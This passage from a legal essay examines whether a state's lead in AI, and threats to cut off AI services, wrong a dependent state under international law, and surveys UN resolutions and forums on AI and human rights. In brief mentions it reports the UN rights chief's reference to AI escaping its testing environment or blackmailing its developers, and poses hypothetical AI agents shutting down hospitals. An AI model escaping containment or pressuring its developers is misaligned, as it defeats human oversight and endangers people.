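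B could still try to distinguish its case. The judges ruled only on the measures before them, none of which threatened to shut down Nicaragua's hospitals and power supply within days. They also quoted a 1972 resolution in which the Organization of American States told its members not to use "economic, political, or any other type of measures to coerce another state".

*Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* (Milanovic, 2023) describes two forms of coercion. In extortion, a state threatens or inflicts harm to make another state meet a demand. In control, a state takes away another's practical ability to make its own choices. A's conditions for continuing service look like extortion. If A secretly used its models to change whom B's welfare system paid, that would look more like control.

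Milanovic would judge whether economic pressure is prohibited intervention by asking whether the weaker state was legally free to decide the matter. He warns against defending such pressure by claiming that economic measures are never coercive. Pressure to make a state keep an existing legal obligation is generally not prohibited intervention, though it may break other rules. If B had promised A in a treaty to apply A's export controls, A could therefore press B to keep that promise. But A could not enforce promises that B had made to someone else. In *Nicaragua*, the Court said that even if Nicaragua had made a binding commitment to the Organization of American States, the United States would not have been entitled to insist that Nicaragua keep it.

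This approach is sensible, but states have not agreed on it. *Revisiting coercion* (2023), a summary of Milanovic's article, quotes Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, as calling the scope of coercion "particularly undertheorized and underdeveloped".

A's lawful freedom to stop supplying B does not by itself make it lawful for A to threaten to stop, though A's lawyers would probably argue that it does. In blackmail, for example, a person may be free to publish an embarrassing truth about a neighbour and still commit a crime by demanding money to keep quiet, because the wrong is using the threat of harm to extract something. It is unsettled whether international law treats threats to cut off trade in the same way.

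### Threats of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. Under the 1996 opinion, a state may not threaten force to make another "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A's demands closely fit this description, but the ban applies only if the harm A threatens counts as force. The governments that drafted the Charter in 1945 rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the ban to economic measures. Ending a service is therefore not force in the usual sense, even if the consequences are severe.

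B would have a stronger case if A had hidden code in B's electricity grid and threatened to use it to wreck the generators. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can be a use of force if its effects resemble those of a bombing. Lubin treats placing such code in peacetime as a kind of war preparation that existing rules barely cover, but a threat to activate the code would be much easier to challenge than its placement.

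A display of strength does not by itself amount to a threat of force. Nicaragua complained about American military manoeuvres near its borders, but the Court was not satisfied that they were a threat of force in the circumstances. So A could publicly demonstrate a powerful cyber model without necessarily threatening anyone.

### Self-determination

The people of B would have to show that A had stopped them from freely determining their political status or pursuing their own development to rely on article 1 of both Covenants. Article 1 comes closest of the binding rules to treating domination itself as a wrong. The General Assembly's declarations of 1960 and 1970 condemn the subjection of peoples to "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation". The 1960 declaration adds that a people's lack of preparation must never be a pretext for delaying its independence. A colonial power therefore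 could not defend its rule by showing that it governed well.

But states wrote those declarations mainly about colonialism and other foreign rule, and B's own parliament still makes its laws. Article 1 also forbids depriving a people of "its own means of subsistence", but A's models do not belong to B.

The best precedent for treating dependence as part of a violation is the International Court of Justice's July 2024 opinion on Israel's conduct in the occupied Palestinian territory. The judges considered that the Palestinians' dependence on Israel for basic goods and services impaired their right to self-determination. But Israel controlled the territory as an occupying power, whereas B bought A's services voluntarily.

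A broader reading of self-determination would apply it to lawmaking. On this view, a people has an exclusive right to choose the laws that govern it at home, so another state wrongs it by legislating for people there without its consent. This is true even if the foreign law is wise and never enforced, because it still makes people adjust their behaviour to satisfy a government that does not answer to them. There are exceptions for laws governing a state's own citizens abroad, and for laws based on rules that the other people has accepted by treaty or custom.

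This reading would raise doubts about much of the regulation that accompanies the AI race. American chip controls apply to companies abroad, as China's suspended rule on rare earths would have done. The EU's data protection law applies to some companies with no presence in Europe. Each of these laws would need a basis in rules that the affected peoples had accepted. (A law that made A's own developer test its agents would be safe, because it would regulate a company in A.)

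The argument is weak as a description of current law. International lawyers generally accept that a state may regulate conduct abroad if the state has a genuine connection to that conduct, and the leading powers all do so. The argument also applies only to laws, and a technological lead is not a law. B's companies might adopt A's standards because they need access to A's market, as many companies outside Europe follow EU rules. The argument is most useful against A's demand that B apply A's export controls, since B would then be enforcing rules that its people had no part in making.

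Self-determination has one practical advantage over the duty to prevent cross-border harm. In 1995 the International Court of Justice held that states owe respect for self-determination to all other states, so another government might complain if B was afraid to. Individuals in B cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee themselves, because it does not accept personal complaints under article 1.

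### The right to an international order

Article 28 of the Universal Declaration promises a rights-respecting international order. It concerns how power is arranged, whereas the other rules mostly concern what a particular state does. The philosopher Thomas Pogge relies on it to argue that human rights are claims about the fairness of shared institutions as well as about individual acts. An order in which one government could switch off the hospitals of a dozen others might fail that standard even if the government never did so.

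People in B would have to show that the international order prevented them from enjoying their rights, and then that A owed them a better order. The claim fails at the second step, because Article 28 does not say who must provide the order and neither Covenant turned it into a separate right. Article 28 gives B a good argument for negotiating new rules but very little basis for a court case.

### State B at three stages

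B's position improves as A moves from having power to using it.

| Test | A holds the lead | A hints at ending service | A demands a change of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of force | No | Only if A hints at destructive sabotage | Only if A threatens destructive sabotage |
| Non-intervention | No | Possibly, if the hint contains a clear demand | B's best claim, despite the ruling on economic pressure |
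| Self-determination | No, because B still governs itself | Unlikely | Arguable, if B has no real choice |
| Article 28 | A criticism of the international order | The same criticism | Supports B's other claims |

The hint is the hardest stage to judge. Suppose B's parliament is debating the liability law, and A's trade minister remarks that A's companies may have to reconsider markets with hostile regulation. She sets no deadline and asks for nothing. A court would need to decide whether she was making a demand or describing a commercial risk. It could look at the timing of her remark, whether A had cut off other countries in similar disputes, and what A's diplomats were saying in private. If she said nothing and B's parliament abandoned the law because its members could guess how A would react, B would have no legal complaint.

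When A makes service conditional on dropping the law, the demand is explicit and the threatened harm is grave, so a court could reasonably find coercion. It could also follow *Nicaragua* and treat the threat as ordinary economic pressure, especially since powerful states often attach conditions to trade. In a real example of a demand backed by economic harm, the White House has proposed threatening tariffs against allies that sell products American firms are barred from selling. This is much closer to the embargo against Nicaragua than to a threat to stop hospitals from working, so a legal challenge to it would be harder to win.

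Giving in could make B's position worse. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. Developing countries wanted the convention to cover economic and political pressure too, but the negotiating conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. If B signed a treaty accepting A's terms, it would probably be bound by them, and A could later say it was only enforcing an agreement.

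### AI sovereignty

Because the law does so little about dependence, many governments are trying to avoid becoming dependent. They call their goal AI sovereignty, which Kurosaki defines as a state's capacity to develop, deploy and control AI systems without depending on foreigners or being manipulated by them. It covers the data, computing power and model weights as well as the finished system. In practice, governments use the term for anything from a chatbot in the national language to publicly funded data centres. Brazil announced a $4 billion plan in 2024, and South Korea is supporting five groups of companies trying to build a competitive Korean model.

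Full independence is out of reach for now. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* notes that many of these projects buy their chips and cloud services from American or Chinese companies. Companies in Taiwan make about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, has about 90 per cent of the market for the lithography machines that chipmakers rely on. B could build its own model and still depend on foreign suppliers to run it. Even so, it would gain some bargaining power, because A could no longer stop everything at once.

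The law also protects a state's choices better than its ability to make them. If A's spies stole the weights of B's new model, B would lose much of the advantage it had paid for. Kurosaki explains that the theft would be hard to call prohibited intervention, because it would not force B's government to change any decision.

A government can also use AI sovereignty against its own people. The Just Security article, by co-authors of Freedom House's annual report on internet freedom, warns that state-backed models may make censorship and surveillance easier. China and Vietnam require chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects. Thailand, where criticism of the monarchy is heavily censored, is developing a model to reflect Thai culture. Iran has designed its national AI platform to work even if the country is cut off from the global internet. The article accepts that governments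 have good reasons to want technology that serves local needs, but urges them to assess the effects on human rights and collect only the data they need.

This matters for B's legal argument because self-determination belongs to B's people. If B's government escaped A's influence by building a system to monitor its critics, B's people might be less free even though the country was more independent. A foreign model that honestly answers questions about B's rulers could serve B's people better than a national model that refuses to answer them.

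### Power without injury

Some philosophers think that A wrongs the people of B before it makes any demand. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that freedom means not being subject to someone else's unchecked power. His standard example is a slave whose kind master may never interfere with him. The slave is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill and has to be careful not to lose it. B's ministers are in a similar position when they drop a policy to avoid annoying A. On this account, A wrongs B's people even while it behaves well, because it could stop behaving well.

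Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that people's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere with them. On this view, a master who will almost certainly interfere reduces freedom far more than a neighbour who merely could. The republican view also seems too broad when applied to states. Large countries have always been able to ruin small ones, and it would be odd to say that every large country wrongs its neighbours merely by existing.

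Pettit's view can answer the second objection because it concerns unchecked power, and A could accept checks without giving up its lead. A could agree to give a year's notice before ending essential services, let an independent tribunal decide disputes, or give B a copy of the model to run on its own machines. B would still be weaker, but A could no longer cut off its hospitals at will. These checks seem better than a ban on leading in AI, because a ban would require someone to decide how capable each country's technology may be.

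International law has adopted only part of this moral claim. It treats colonial rule as wrong even when the ruler is benevolent, and it forbids coercion in matters that a state may decide for itself, though it is unclear how far that covers economic pressure. It does not treat a technological lead, or another country's dependence on it, as a wrong. Similarly, EU competition law allows a company to hold a dominant position in a market but not to abuse it. A regulator can fine a company that breaks this rule, but no regulator has that power over A.

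## What states have accepted about AI and human rights

Most claims that people in State B could bring against State A depend on a broad reading of a state's duties abroad. Independent experts, UN committees and the Inter-American Court developed that reading, and the United States rejects it. Governments have adopted UN resolutions on human rights and new technology since 2019 and now widely agree that human rights law applies to AI, but they have agreed on much less about what one state owes another state's people.

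### How practice becomes custom

Customary law depends on both what states do and what they believe the law requires. In 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice held that state practice must be "extensive and virtually uniform" and must include the states whose interests are specially affected. Those include states that AI could harm as well as the leading AI powers. If an AI agent from state A can shut down hospitals in state B, B has at least as much at stake as A.

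Some governments already protect people abroad through their own laws. Since 2017, France has required large companies to plan how they will prevent serious human rights violations in their operations at home and abroad. Since 2021, the EU has required licences for exports of some surveillance technology that a buyer might use for repression. A government may pass such laws because it thinks they are good policy, not because it believes international law requires them. In 2023, the United States and more than 20 other countries published an expressly voluntary code of conduct on export controls and human rights.

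UN resolutions can be evidence of what states believe, but a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered General Assembly resolutions that had repeatedly declared the use of those weapons illegal. The Court did not accept them as proof of a customary ban because so many states had voted against them or abstained. By contrast, the Assembly's 1960 declaration on colonialism passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, and dozens of colonies became independent over the following decade. In 2019 the Court held that the declaration reflected customary law on self-determination.

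When a UN body adopts a resolution without a vote, outsiders have a harder time telling what each government believes. A delegation may let a text pass because the text is not binding, or because the delegation does not want to be seen opposing human rights. Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* reports that China and India did not ask for a vote on a 2023 resolution that covered AI, but disassociated themselves from the consensus. China's representative complained of "controversial content". Anyone who knew only that the Human Rights Council had adopted the text by consensus would have counted both governments as supporters.

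A state can also exempt itself from a new customary rule by objecting clearly and consistently while the rule is forming, unless the rule is a peremptory norm. The United States has objected for years to the view that the ICCPR applies abroad, including in its comments on general comment 36. Even if most other states accepted that view as custom, the US government could argue that it was not bound.

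### Resolution 63/15

On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it. The Council consists of 47 elected governments, so it can show what states think better than the Human Rights Committee can. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Yuval Shany, who was responsible for the draft of general comment 36, describes the resolution as the Council's first detailed one devoted only to AI's effects on human rights, although earlier ones had covered AI among other technologies.

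The resolution has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. The preamble refers to both Covenants, the UN's principles on business and human rights and the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. It recognises that AI could improve health care and education but also threaten privacy, free expression, equal treatment and decent working conditions. It supports human rights due diligence and impact assessments by states and businesses. It also supports technology transfer and access to open models, so that developing countries can take a full part in discussions about AI. This would be useful to B in negotiations, but the Council's requests to states are in the operative paragraphs, and the preamble only gives the reasons for the resolution.

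In the operative paragraphs, the Council reaffirms that international law applies to the design, development, deployment, use and governance of AI. State A therefore could not dismiss human rights as irrelevant to a model still in development. The Council also calls on states to consider human rights when they regulate AI, take appropriate measures against harmful effects, take account of different national capacities, and promote other states' participation in AI regulation. The call for participation gives State B an argument against having to adopt standards that A wrote alone.

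None of this settles the dispute about jurisdiction. A government can agree that human rights law applies to AI and still maintain that it owes the relevant duties only to people on its territory or under its control. The patients in B would need states to accept a more specific duty, such as preventing AI companies from endangering people in other countries.

The resolution may be more significant for military AI. Shany includes international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, among the branches of law that may apply. That law would have little relevance if the Council had been thinking only of civilian systems. The General Assembly had been more cautious, and Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* notes that its US-led and China-led resolutions were both limited to the "non-military domain". Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) argues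 that states have widely accepted basic principles of transparency, accountability and oversight for AI in general, but that their discussions of military AI have lagged behind.

Shany welcomes resolution 63/15 but thinks it falls short in several ways. He had already argued for a more ambitious project in his white paper *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025). In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups regret that the resolution does not deal adequately with AI surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association, and say they wanted stronger wording on marginalised groups. But they welcome its attention to economic and social rights, and to the concentration of AI development and the resulting wealth in a few hands. States can acknowledge that concentration without accepting that a leading state must share its technology.

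China sponsored a different resolution, on accessibility, which the Council had adopted by consensus the day before. China's state news agency reports that it did so on behalf of 47 states (Xinhua, 2026). The resolution also covers AI, and asks states to prioritize innovation, inclusion, openness, fairness and safety when they develop new technologies. Its supporters say it also calls for technical assistance to developing countries. China is therefore willing to discuss AI at the Council in terms of human rights, at least when the subject is access to technology.

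### The resolution the United States led

The best evidence of American agreement is a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that the United States drafted and the General Assembly adopted in March 2024. Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reports that more than 120 other states co-sponsored it and that it passed without a vote. The Assembly endorsed respect for human rights throughout the design, development and use of AI. As Opinio Juris notes, it also called on states not to use AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's enjoyment of their rights.

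The United States led this resolution, so it cannot easily argue that human rights have no place in AI policy. But the Assembly called on states to act without declaring that they already had a legal duty to do so. The Biden administration negotiated the resolution before the present government adopted its policy of AI dominance. The new policy makes the American position less consistent, but it does not cancel the earlier one, because a state's legal views do not disappear when its president changes.

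### The first Global Dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first meeting on AI governance open to every state under a General Assembly mandate. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

The governments there disagreed about how much human rights should matter. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". The statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did the statements by Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes international cooperation on AI capacity-building.

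This is a problem for the broad view of duties abroad, because people in developing countries would benefit most from it, yet their governments did not rely on it when they had a good opportunity. Still, one short statement is weak evidence that a government rejects human rights. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is largely about human rights. Some governments may have avoided human rights language because they did not want other states to examine how they treat their own people.

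Access to AI was the recurring theme, along with helping countries govern the technology once they have it. *Dialogue as Governance* identifies access as the topic on which governments might make commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development. B may therefore have a better chance of getting a medical model through a development agreement than through a claim that A violated the right to health. An agreement might also be more useful, since it could cover training and maintenance as well as the model.

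Agreement on the UN's own role is fragile, however. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution on AI governance that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the EU objected. Fewer than half of the 183 states that took part supported the draft, so it would be poor evidence of a general legal belief. The vote also did not divide states by their views on human rights, because the EU relies on human rights law and still objected.

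### Red lines and exports

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, wants governments to go further. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on "red lines" that the technology must never cross. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers "is AI that is too powerful". *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026) reports that he also called for independent verification of AI safety and planned to write to AI companies.

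Türk addressed the governments with the most power over the source of the danger, which is consistent with the Inter-American Court's reasoning. But he is a UN official, and his speech is not state practice. He also asked governments to agree on limits, which suggests he did not think they had already accepted them. His office had published a report in June on states' duties to carry out human rights due diligence for AI. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* says the report covers the sale of AI systems as well as their development and use, with particular attention to high-risk public and military uses. The report also recommends more cooperation on cross-border risks, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

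The governments that signed the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that support human rights online, came closer to accepting responsibility for effects abroad. They call on governments and companies not to develop, deploy or export AI systems that "can predictably be used to undermine human rights", including through unlawful surveillance. They also propose that states explore shared systems for reporting the misuse of AI, and that developers show they can deactivate a system that causes unforeseen harm.

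Their wording on exports resembles the foreseeability test in the Maastricht Principles and has the same weakness, since a literal reading would rule out exporting most capable general-purpose models. The signatories write that states "must" abide by their existing international obligations, but they ask everyone to "work constructively together" towards a list of actions that includes the one on exports. This wording makes it hard to argue that the signatories thought the law already required them to control these exports. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the coalition.

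### The two leading AI powers

Resolution 63/15 is very little evidence of the American position, because the United States was not a member of the Human Rights Council when the Council adopted it. The last US term ended in 2024, and in February 2025 Trump ordered an end to American participation. The US government has also refused to take part in the review of its human rights record. ISHR and other groups want the Council to hold a special debate on this refusal, which they fear will weaken a process meant to cover every UN member. Staying away from the Council does not release the United States from its obligations under the ICCPR.

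China was a member of the Council in October 2026 and could have asked for a vote on resolution 63/15. Its decision not to is better evidence of agreement than the United States' absence, but the events of 2023 show why it is not proof. China has signed but not ratified the ICCPR, so it must not defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify. This is much less demanding than carrying out the treaty. The United States is in the same position under the ICESCR.

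The EU alone cannot make up for the two leading powers' reluctance. Risse argues that regulation can serve human rights only where a government has the power to enforce its rules, control over the technology and a real commitment to rights. He finds that none of China, the United States and the EU has all three. The EU comes closest on commitment, but American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. European practice could help start a customary rule, but the rule would do little for the patients in B unless the governments with power over the developers followed it.

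### Where someone could complain

A person abroad with a complaint against the United States or China would have few options, and only the International Court of Justice could give a binding judgment.

| Forum | Who may complain | Is the United States bound by the procedure? | Is China? | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee, personal complaints | A victim | No | No | Findings that are not formally binding |
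| Human Rights Committee, complaints between states | A state that has also accepted the procedure | Yes | No | An attempt at settlement and a report |
| Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, complaints between states | Any state that is party to the racial discrimination convention | Yes | Yes | Conciliation and recommendations |
| Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | Any person or group, usually after trying American courts | Yes, but the government denies that the findings are binding | No | Findings and recommendations |
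| Human Rights Council complaint procedure | Any person or group | Yes, as a UN member | Yes, as a UN member | Confidential review, with public action in rare cases |
| International Court of Justice | A state | Only if it has consented | Only if it has consented | A binding judgment |

The Inter-American Commission is probably the best place for families to bring a complaint against the United States. Although the United States has not ratified the American Convention, the Commission can examine complaints against it under the 1948 American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man. In 2018 the Commission found the United States responsible for violating the rights of civilians in Panama during the 1989 invasion. American soldiers carried out that invasion, so the families of patients killed by a private company's agent would have to persuade the Commission to apply the Inter-American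 Court's test of control over the source of harm.

Every state that joins the racial discrimination convention, including the United States and China, automatically accepts complaints from other members, which is unusual. The convention would not help with an attack that harmed everyone in a hospital alike. In a 2021 case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the International Court of Justice held that the convention does not cover differences in treatment based on current nationality, so B could not complain merely that A protected its own citizens better. B would have a more plausible case if A had knowingly let a company export a facial recognition system that led police to arrest innocent members of one ethnic group.

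The Human Rights Council's procedure accepts complaints about any country, but only about a consistent pattern of gross violations, so a single intrusion would not qualify. The procedure is also secretive. ISHR reports that in 2026 the Council closed a case about Tajikistan, the first to reach the full Council since 2014, without publishing the outcome. People abroad can also ask one of the UN's special rapporteurs to write to the government concerned. This is quicker and does not depend on any treaty, but the government can ignore the letter. The UN's financial crisis has already reduced the resources for this work.

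### Signs that the law had moved

The clearest sign that a state accepted a legal duty would be its government explaining that it had restrained an AI company because international law required it to protect people abroad. Suppose country A restored its rule on reporting safety tests and extended it to dangers in other countries. If A's ministers told parliament that the change was sensible policy, it would be useful as state practice but weak evidence of a legal duty. If they said that A owed it to people in country B under international law, other governments could cite the statement when asking countries that host AI developers to do the same.

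How states respond to accidents may reveal more about the duties they accept than what they say at conferences. After an intrusion like the one in Australia, the injured state could complain only to the company, or it could accuse the company's host government of breaking a legal duty. Repeated accusations against host governments would show that injured states believed the duty existed. The replies would be just as important, because a host government that claimed to have taken reasonable care, instead of denying that it owed anything, would be accepting the standard.

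National courts can contribute too, because their decisions count as state practice. A ruling that let foreign patients sue a regulator for failing to supervise an AI developer would be particularly valuable if it relied on international law and came from a country with a leading developer. The German ruling in the Ramstein case is a partial precedent, but the judges relied mainly on Germany's own constitution.

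Resolutions could be better evidence if they were more specific. The Human Rights Council could ask states to prevent AI companies on their territory from causing serious harm to people abroad, and describe this as an existing obligation. A recorded vote on that text would be more informative than another consensus, even if some states voted against it. Experts are already discussing possible UN standards. The Geneva Academy's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights Standard Setting* (2026) describes an informal consultation in August 2026 at which a small group looked for gaps in current protection. Governments would still have to adopt any standards the experts proposed, and then act as if bound by them.
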